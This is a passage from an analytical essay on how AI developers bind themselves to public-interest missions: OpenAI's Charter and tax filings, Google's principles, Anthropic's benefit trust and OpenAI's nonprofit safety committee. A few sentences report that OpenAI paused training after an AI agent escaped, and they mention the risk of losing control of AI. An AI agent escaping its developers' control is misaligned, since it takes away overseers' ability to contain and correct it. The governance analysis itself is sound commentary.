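The Charter's stop-and-assist clause officially still stands. Altman neither mentions nor withdraws the Charter in this text, and in mid-August it was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. OpenAI had also agreed, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), that its new public benefit corporation would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". Desmarais, in the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, nevertheless treated Altman's text as an update and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

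OpenAI has nevertheless stopped mentioning the Charter in places where one would expect it. In a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) says that five core principles, the new ones, guide its work. The plan that Altman and Pachocki published five days later doesn't refer to the Charter either, though it does support an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

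This omission is awkward because Altman promises in the new principles, under "adaptability", that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. If the company has quietly dropped stop-and-assist, it has broken that promise; otherwise, it should be able to explain how the clause would work. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, asked for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to confirm the commitment and describe any preparations for carrying it out.

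### The mission on the tax form

OpenAI's nonprofit also has to describe its mission every year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether the organisation should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording from the nine filings for 2016 to 2024, which contain six versions of the mission.

In 2016 OpenAI's stated goal was to develop digital intelligence for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and share its plans openly. It removed the sentence about openness in 2018. By 2021 its goal had changed from helping the world build safe AI to building general-purpose AI itself and deploying it responsibly. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making the goal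 AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its 2024 filing, OpenAI stated only that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement drew press coverage. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) wrote that the word had appeared in every earlier filing. Her transcript shows it only from 2022, though every filing before the removal referred to "safe" AI in some way. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the change, said that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. He also warned that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for something their mission doesn't mention.

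The deletion of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change in intent than it appears. The remaining sentence is nearly the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also lacked the word, although the Charter goes on to promise "safe and beneficial AGI". In 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice also described the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Ebrahim's concern about accountability is stronger, because a board can more easily ignore a duty that must be inferred from another document.

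The filing also no longer describes OpenAI as free from the need to make money, and it no longer promises to distribute the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. These deletions deserved more attention than they got. A company could satisfy the remaining sentence by making everyone on Earth slightly better off while keeping nearly all of the gain for its shareholders.

### Google's list of things it would not build

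In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published Google's AI Principles, which set out seven objectives for AI and listed applications that the company would not pursue.

The objectives included a test that the OpenAI Charter lacks. Google would consider a broad range of social and economic factors and proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks and downsides. Of all the texts discussed here, this comes closest to requiring an impact assessment. But it covered only applications, so Google could train a general-purpose model without assessing the model's effect on society. The test also allowed gains for some people to offset losses for others. A customer-support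 model that saved businesses far more than it cost call-centre workers could pass, even though it would fail a literal reading of OpenAI's "benefit of all". Google's internal reviewers weighed the benefits and risks, and the company did not promise to publish the results.

The list was easier to check. It ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, though here Google again allowed itself to weigh benefits against risks. The weapons ban covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, so Google could still sell general computing services to an army. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Even so, a journalist who found a contract for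 targeting software could have compared it with the list without knowing Google's internal estimates.

Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used the familiar argument about rivals to justify changing the promise. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

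The revised principles keep the weighing of benefits against risks and extend it to developing models as well as applications. This is an improvement if Google applies the test seriously, because it now comes earlier. The principles also keep a reference to international law and human rights as something the company's oversight should respect. But Google gave up the part that outsiders could check most easily, which included a flat ban on weapons. The change can be defended on the grounds that such a ban also excludes defensive systems a democracy may need, and that judging each case separately can tell the two apart, though the public then has to trust judgments it can't see.

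### Statements on superintelligence

Microsoft, Meta and xAI have mostly published visions. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people, operate within limits and focus on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. This is at least a decision about the goal, which is the earliest thing a company can examine for social impact. A month later he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could escape human control. That is a condition for stopping development, though Microsoft would decide when a system had met it.

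Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone in July 2025. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, in his view, want to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. On the risks, he said only that Meta would need to be rigorous in reducing them and careful about what it released openly. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the mission of understanding the universe. He argued that a sufficiently curious AI would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting, but this is a prediction about AI behavior and doesn't commit xAI to anything.

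OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores.

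A shared number would improve on "value-aligned" because outsiders could compare companies if they all tested their models on the same text. But like any laboratory test, it would miss most of a model's effects on society. Constantin also points out that the statement doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a consequence for a breach.

In its 2018 stop-and-assist commitment, OpenAI promised to give way on its own. Now it proposes rules that would apply to every laboratory, so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. Common limits would do more to stop a race than one company's withdrawal, because the others could keep racing if only one withdrew. But until the others agree, OpenAI can continue. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost", so it can evidently choose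 to stop without an agreement.

### From principle to obligation

A published principle can still give employees something to cite when they object to what their company does. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter arguing that the company's military contracts conflicted with its AI Principles, Time magazine later reported. Nine months after the letter, Google deleted the principles' list of applications it would not pursue.

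Outside critics can do the same for as long as the text stays public, as Not For Private Gain did with stop-and-assist. They have more leverage if the principle is written into an agreement that the company cannot change alone. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General ends only if both sides consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But it requires OpenAI only to "publish" the Charter, whereas the Delaware Department of Justice refers to the company "using" its principles. California's list of changes that require 21 days' notice includes the corporation's mission but not the Charter. A judge hearing a dispute over stop-and-assist would still have to decide what "value-aligned" means and whether a trigger that "might be" typical had been met.

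## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

A company can bind itself more tightly by writing its purpose into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with a state. Directors' legal duties depend on that document, and changing it requires a formal vote. Anthropic's certificate has included a public purpose since 2021, and the certificate of OpenAI's business has included one since 2025. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' financial interests.

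### What Delaware law asks of directors

A Delaware PBC has to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate. Anthropic's earliest version promised to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". The newer wording omits "social", but both are so broad that a court would struggle to find an AI product that fell outside them.

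The directors then have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the stated benefit, and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A call-centre worker who loses her job to an Anthropic model is one of those people, so the directors may consider her interests for their own sake.

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors need a business reason to pursue a social benefit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the directors of Craigslist had justified as protecting the site's community-minded culture. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote stockholder value. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company did to the rest of the economy, because most investors also own shares in other companies. The court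 dismissed the case because the directors' job was to look after the value of Meta.

The statute doesn't rank the three interests. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Suppose a PBC's board reads a careful study predicting that its next model will eliminate 200,000 support jobs and speed up service for millions of customers. The law protects the board's decision whether it releases the model or withholds it and loses the revenue.

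A board that never asked about jobs would be in a weaker position because it would not have informed itself. The need for directors to inform themselves is the closest PBC law comes to requiring a prior impact assessment. But they don't have to write the study down, compare alternatives or let the public comment on it.

A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must give the company's public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well it has met the objectives. The company can choose its own standards and keep the report private unless its certificate or bylaws require otherwise.

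The statute lets only shareholders sue over the balance, so the people affected have no claim of their own. The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round (Anthropic, 2026), 2% would have cost about $19 billion. Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, $2 million worth has been enough. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the closing price on 20 November as $88.91, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares.

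The listing therefore cut the price of the stake needed to sue by a factor of nearly 10,000, to an amount a foundation or campaign group could afford. Winning would still be hard, because the test is so lenient toward directors. Directors would also rarely have to pay damages, since the statute does not treat balancing interests badly as disloyalty or bad faith unless they had a conflict of interest. A plaintiff's best hope would be a court order stopping the decision.

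A PBC can also give up that status. Since 2020, doing so has by default required only a board resolution and a majority of the shareholders' votes, the same as for most other changes to a certificate of incorporation.

Anthropic recognised most of these limits in 2023. It explained that PBC status made it legal for directors to weigh the public's interests but gave them no incentive to do so, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. A company can also affect people who never deal with it and so, unlike its customers and suppliers, can't bargain with it over price. Economists call these effects externalities, and Anthropic thought AI's might be larger than any before. It therefore created a shareholder with no financial interest in the company.

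### Five kinds of share

That shareholder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as one of several parties with a special kind of stock. The company filed this version of the prospectus on 17 November, two days before trading began.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
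| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only Class A shares were for sale. Buyers got a share of the profits and very little influence. The single Class F share carries slightly more votes than all the other shares put together (50.1 for every 49.9), so outside investors could not win a general vote even if they all agreed. Any Class A shares the founders own add to that majority. So do the shares of two charities, which Dario Amodei votes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO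 exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The board has seven seats. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust appoints and removes four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

Press accounts nevertheless disagree about who controls Anthropic. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) says the trust controls the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further and says the trust can stop company decisions. After reading through the October version of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust.

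The prospectus doesn't support Bilanz's claim as a general rule. The trust can choose and dismiss directors, but its stock has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, and the directors run the company. Kahn's description is closer, but the prospectus gives the trust the authority to elect and remove its directors only "generally", with important exceptions.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found one of them in the proposed certificate, which requires additional approval for one of the trust's four seats. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats freely, and its majority depends on the fourth. The employees' shares appear to matter here. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them in September as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If a disputed appointment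 goes to the employees, the founders can deny the trust its majority by persuading the staff, which would explain Mowshowitz's conclusion.

This makes employees more important than they usually are at a public company. Many of them joined because of Anthropic's mission, but they also receive part of their pay in shares, so a costly delay would affect their own finances. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an employee revolt helped bring him back within days.

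Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. As a result, a member of management can help nominate directors, although the trust was meant to make the board more independent of management.

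Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### The trustees and their powers

The trust is what Delaware calls a purpose trust. It serves an aim, here the same as Anthropic's own. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees, so somebody else has to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the law allows the trust's founding agreement to name its enforcers. They were the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, so their account is well informed but hardly neutral.

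The original agreement named the company and groups of shareholders with a large enough stake. The terms filed in 2026 also give the trustees and the founders' company their own rights. Sharma reports that other shareholders need at least 10% of the relevant votes to sue, not counting the founders' special share. They must have held that stake for a year beforehand and keep it throughout the case.

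Reuters expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If every share carried a vote, 10% of the votes would cost $150 billion. The nonvoting Class N shares lower that figure, but it is still far above the $2 million in shares that a shareholder needs to sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Anyone who first bought shares at the listing also has to wait until November 2027.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts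 about the trustees' independence. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, though, so they have no direct financial reason to favour a launch.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The trustees appointed in 2026 come from other fields and include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

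That worry is reasonable for catastrophic risk, where a trustee may have to judge a technical argument that the company's own researchers dispute. On wages, courts and elections, the same background may be an advantage. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workforces and economies. He can't do that just by electing directors, and would need to see the company's plans early enough to influence them.

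Trustees have a right to advance notice of certain board actions, such as a merger, that could significantly change the company or its business. A new model less clearly qualifies, since Anthropic releases several a year and most leave the business much as it was. For routine launches, the trustees' broad right to ask for information and resources is more useful. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can sometimes refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or because a request would take effort clearly out of proportion to its value. An impact study that Anthropic had already written would be hard to withhold on either ground, but the right to information doesn't oblige the company to carry out a study.

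The trust's designers also wanted a way to correct their mistakes. In the 2023 version, the trustees could change the trust with the agreement of the shareholders or, until the trust controlled a majority of board seats, the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Critics can fairly call this a way for investors to escape the trust's control, though defenders can answer that a self-selecting body of five people that nobody could remove would be dangerous to put in charge of AGI.

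The special powers also limit each other. Under the default rules, the founders have enough votes to approve giving up Anthropic's PBC status, but the board has to propose the change first, and the trust's four directors can block that proposal. If those directors proposed the change themselves, the founders could vote it down.

### A release that the trust wants to delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that is very good at running call centres. The trustees want to delay the launch by three months to study how the model will affect employment in the Philippines and elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thinks the study can continue after the launch.

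The trustees would first ask for the company's tests, forecasts and launch plans. They could put their case to Amodei, but he would be free to disagree. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final judgment on risk assessments and the resulting plans. Sharma describes one exception, in which both the board and the trust have to approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable.

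In that situation the trustees can block a release by withholding their approval, so Bilanz is right about at least one kind of decision. But the policy covers severe dangers, so Anthropic would not normally need the trust's approval to justify a release by arguing that a competitor will automate the same call centres anyway.

The trustees would therefore have to go through the board. Its safety and risk committee helps oversee models, but the full board has the authority to instruct the chief executive. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires release decisions to go to the directors, so somebody would have to put the launch on the agenda.

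If Dario and Daniela Amodei and the third director whom the founders' votes elect all opposed a delay, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for it. They might not, because each has a legal duty to balance the three interests independently, and following the trustees' request would not by itself meet that duty. A vacant seat would make a delay even harder to pass. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four seats was vacant on 7 October, a few weeks before the listing. That left three directors on each side, and under the certificate then in force the chief executive broke ties.

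If one of its directors voted with Amodei, the trust could remove that director and appoint another. If that director held the seat that needs additional approval, the founders could contest the replacement, and the employees might end up making the decision. The dispute could easily take longer than the three months the trustees wanted, and the launch could go ahead in the meantime.

If the trust won, its majority could order the delay and, as a last resort, dismiss Amodei. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, but they could campaign among employees and investors to change the trust. A shareholder could sue over either the delay or the release, but would probably lose, since a reasonable director could approve either waiting three months to study mass unemployment or releasing without the wait.

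The call-centre workers have no part in any of this. Their interests count only if a director or trustee decides to raise them.

Sharma suggests that boards should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, since nobody will use a safeguard that causes a financial crisis. Anthropic could apparently afford such a delay. According to Zinner, it kept about $117 billion from the share offering and a simultaneous private sale. That is almost seven times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and delaying one model would not stop sales of the others.

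A longer halt would be much harder, because suppliers and lenders can make a pause expensive without needing a vote. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google has since bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, and Zinner calculates that another $10 billion of financing remains available, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has offered to lend Anthropic the money to rent them through $42 billion of notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, interest would add about $3.8 billion to its debt in the first year.

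### What the trust has changed so far

The clearest result of the trust's power is its choice of directors. In October its appointees to the board were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell were also the only members of the safety and risk committee, so no founder sat on it. The people checking the founders' decisions on safety therefore owed their seats to the trust rather than to the founders, though this doesn't prove that the committee has ever stopped anything.

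The trust reportedly influenced Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model. That would be what the trust's designers hoped for, but a company worried about lawsuits or its reputation might have restricted a dangerous model even without the trust. Determining the trust's contribution would require knowing what management had planned before the trustees gave their views.

In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assessed its progress towards five goals: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing the benefits with everyone. It promises to publish such a report every year, twice as often as the law requires, and the trust contributes a closing commentary. The goals cover more of society than most safety policies do, but Anthropic set them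 and judged its own progress after building the models.

Daniela Amodei's foreword gives concrete examples, nearly all of them benefits. Claude helps officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo respond to Ebola, and clinic data it organised in Burkina Faso revealed a rise in pneumonia cases. An assessment made before building AGI would also list the expected losses, including jobs.

Anthropic also has a public benefit fund to give money away, and Zinner treats who chooses the recipients as part of the company's governance. But the fund can at most compensate people for a decision the company has already made, and a displaced worker in Manila has no particular claim on it.

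### Companies without a public benefit

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are ordinary for-profit corporations. Their directors don't have to name a public benefit or report on one, though they have more freedom than the Craigslist case might suggest. Judges rarely second-guess business decisions, so if Alphabet's board delayed a model for fear of regulation, lawsuits or angry employees, a court would almost certainly accept that the delay served shareholders' long-term interest. But the directors can't safely admit that they chose a delay knowing it would permanently cost shareholders money. A PBC's directors can, which may be the most useful thing about the legal form for them.

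Founders already control two of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet. They could protect a cautious decision from impatient investors much as Anthropic's founders could. But no trust elects Meta's directors, so nobody in Meta's governance structure could press Zuckerberg to be more cautious than he wished. Microsoft has neither a controlling founder nor a trust, and its shareholders elect the whole board.

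xAI began with a public purpose and gave it up. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. It had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. In the meantime Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in 2026. The episode shows how little protection the legal form provides when one person controls the votes and no independent body has to agree. The public learned of the change long after it had happened.

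### Does the structure matter?

Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, asked whether these legal differences affect what companies do. Her study for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), compared Alphabet's ordinary corporation, OpenAI's successive forms and Anthropic's combination of a PBC and a trust. She described the structures, examined the companies' practices under them and looked for ways to enforce their missions. She concluded that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market", settling any conflict in favour of financial interest.

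She attributes this mainly to cost. Training and running AI systems takes more and more capital, so a company with a mission needs investors, who expect a return. Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, under 4% of its $33.2 billion in revenue, but it came shortly before one of the largest share sales in history.

The history of these companies mostly supports her. OpenAI was still under a nonprofit's control when it stopped describing itself as free from the need to make money. Google gave up its ban on weapons. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A company with that business plan will find it hard to pause development for a study of call centres.

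But her word "any" goes too far. Google declined to renew Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, even though it was an ordinary corporation with legal reason to take the money. OpenAI also said that its pause in September 2026 was costly. Lévesque could answer that both companies were protecting their long-term interests, since Google needed its engineers and OpenAI could not risk another escape. That may well be true, but if keeping employees and avoiding disasters both count as financial interests, almost no decision could count against her conclusion.

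Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of legal form, since they differ in their founders, products and funding as well as their certificates of incorporation. OpenAI can be compared with its earlier self, but its models became far more powerful and its competitors far stronger while its structure changed.

The cases support a narrower conclusion, that no legal structure has yet kept a leading developer from building its next model or required it to study the model's effects on society beforehand. Anthropic's trust could do more than it has visibly done so far, because it can replace directors without investors' approval. The best evidence against Lévesque would be a recorded vote in which the trust's directors overruled the chief executive and the company lost money as a result. No such vote is public, and Delaware law would not require Anthropic to publish one.

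## OpenAI's nonprofit control

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of OpenAI's business, whereas the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The nonprofit's board has also dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, which Anthropic's trust has never done to its own company's, though he returned within five days.

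### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The earliest investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission.

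On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

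The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because the employees could go and work elsewhere. The episode is less informative about social impact, since the board never showed that it had acted over the dangers of a particular model. But any future board that wants to hold back a valuable product could face the same problem.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for shares, and spend the proceeds on charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, when news of the plan emerged. Her office hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit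 became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the business as controlled by the Foundation and sharing its mission.

### What the attorneys general obtained

California's and Delaware's conditions largely match. California's are in the memorandum that Bonta's office signed with OpenAI, and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarized on 28 October 2025.

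The Foundation holds special Class N shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.) The Foundation can also remove directors, though Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that this right is not exclusive. Someone else could therefore remove a director, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors. However, the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and the Foundation's control with them, whenever it chooses.

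On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests, which is a stricter rule than directors of other public benefit corporations face. If delaying a model that is good at hacking would cost $2 billion in revenue, Anthropic's directors could weigh shareholders' loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors could not.

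OpenAI has argued since its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge to fulfil its mission. A director who believes this could still count the $2 billion as money for the mission, and a court would have trouble telling that director from one who was thinking about the share price.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation and oversees how the company develops and deploys models, can act more directly. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, usually have to work through directors to get a launch delayed. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to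 be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The California Attorney General can enforce the agreement. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation pays for any experts the office hires to review major transactions. At Anthropic, by contrast, enforcement of the trust depends on the company, the founders, the trustees and very large shareholders. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". But an attorney general has many other cases, and a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can't make him bring a case.

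### What counts as safety and security

The committee's powers and the mission-only rule apply only to "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what that phrase covers. The phrase must cover a model that can help make a pathogen. It probably also covers a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, since the memorandum separately commits OpenAI to keep reducing "risks to teens and others".

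Jobs are much more doubtful. The memorandum mentions them only as something that OpenAI creates in California.

If unemployment in call centres is not a safety issue, the committee has no say over the launch of the customer-support model, and the directors go back to balancing the workers' interests against the shareholders'. This is an odd result, because the mission is to benefit all of humanity, including those workers. But the rule that puts the mission above profit applies only to safety issues, which probably don't include unemployment.

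The committee could argue that mass unemployment is a security matter because it threatens public order, but that would be a stretch. Its authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that refers to "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, which sounds like testing and access controls. OpenAI could settle how far that authority extends by publishing its contract with the committee, as Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked. The campaign also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, another decision with effects on society well beyond model safety.

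The Foundation can remove directors who neglect AI's effect on jobs, since its power to remove them isn't limited to particular subjects. But removing directors would be a drastic way to get a study of that effect.

Timing is another problem. Both attorneys general describe the committee's strongest power as halting a release, which comes after OpenAI has already built the model. The committee also oversees development, and its approval right may extend to a training run, but neither official text mentions stopping one.

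### Two delays and two boards

In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, about how the committee had used its powers. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and many others when the committee's requests for information had delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is better evidence than anything public about Anthropic's trust, because a witness under oath has said that the body really did slow the company down. It counts against Lévesque's conclusion that all these structures follow the market in the end. It also counts against Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. (One could say that it tried to in November 2023.)

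OpenAI has not released the details needed to judge how much the two delays matter, such as which models they affected, how long they lasted and what changed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays it asked for caused them little trouble. The committee has had its authority since 2024, so the delays may have come before the restructuring.

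The committee's independence is also questionable. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee had four members at the time of the restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaigning lawyers. The other three must therefore have sat on both boards. They might approve a launch schedule as company directors and then have to decide, as committee members, whether to stop the launch.

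Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is planning, whereas a separate board might see only what managers chose to send it. But the overlap almost removes the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, because most of those voting, including Altman, who sits on both boards, would be voting on themselves or close colleagues.

The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to find one more director who would serve only on its board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, and also made him a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He therefore seems unlikely to approve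 releases automatically.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company's first year under the agreement, complains that the appointment came at the last minute, though by its own count it was about six weeks early. Its stronger objection is that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, now serve the Foundation alone, so the other nine could easily outvote them. The two have a better chance on the committee, where they need one more vote for a majority if Christiano's arrival raised its membership from four to five.

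Some directors also have their own business interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI's website features as customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in around nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into his dealings. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner that sells AI agents for customer service. Sierra would have a direct interest in any proposal to hold back a customer-service model while researchers studied call-centre jobs.

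The memorandum addresses such conflicts mainly by requiring that most of the company's directors be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer on where their loyalties lie.

### Oversight and the Hugging Face incident

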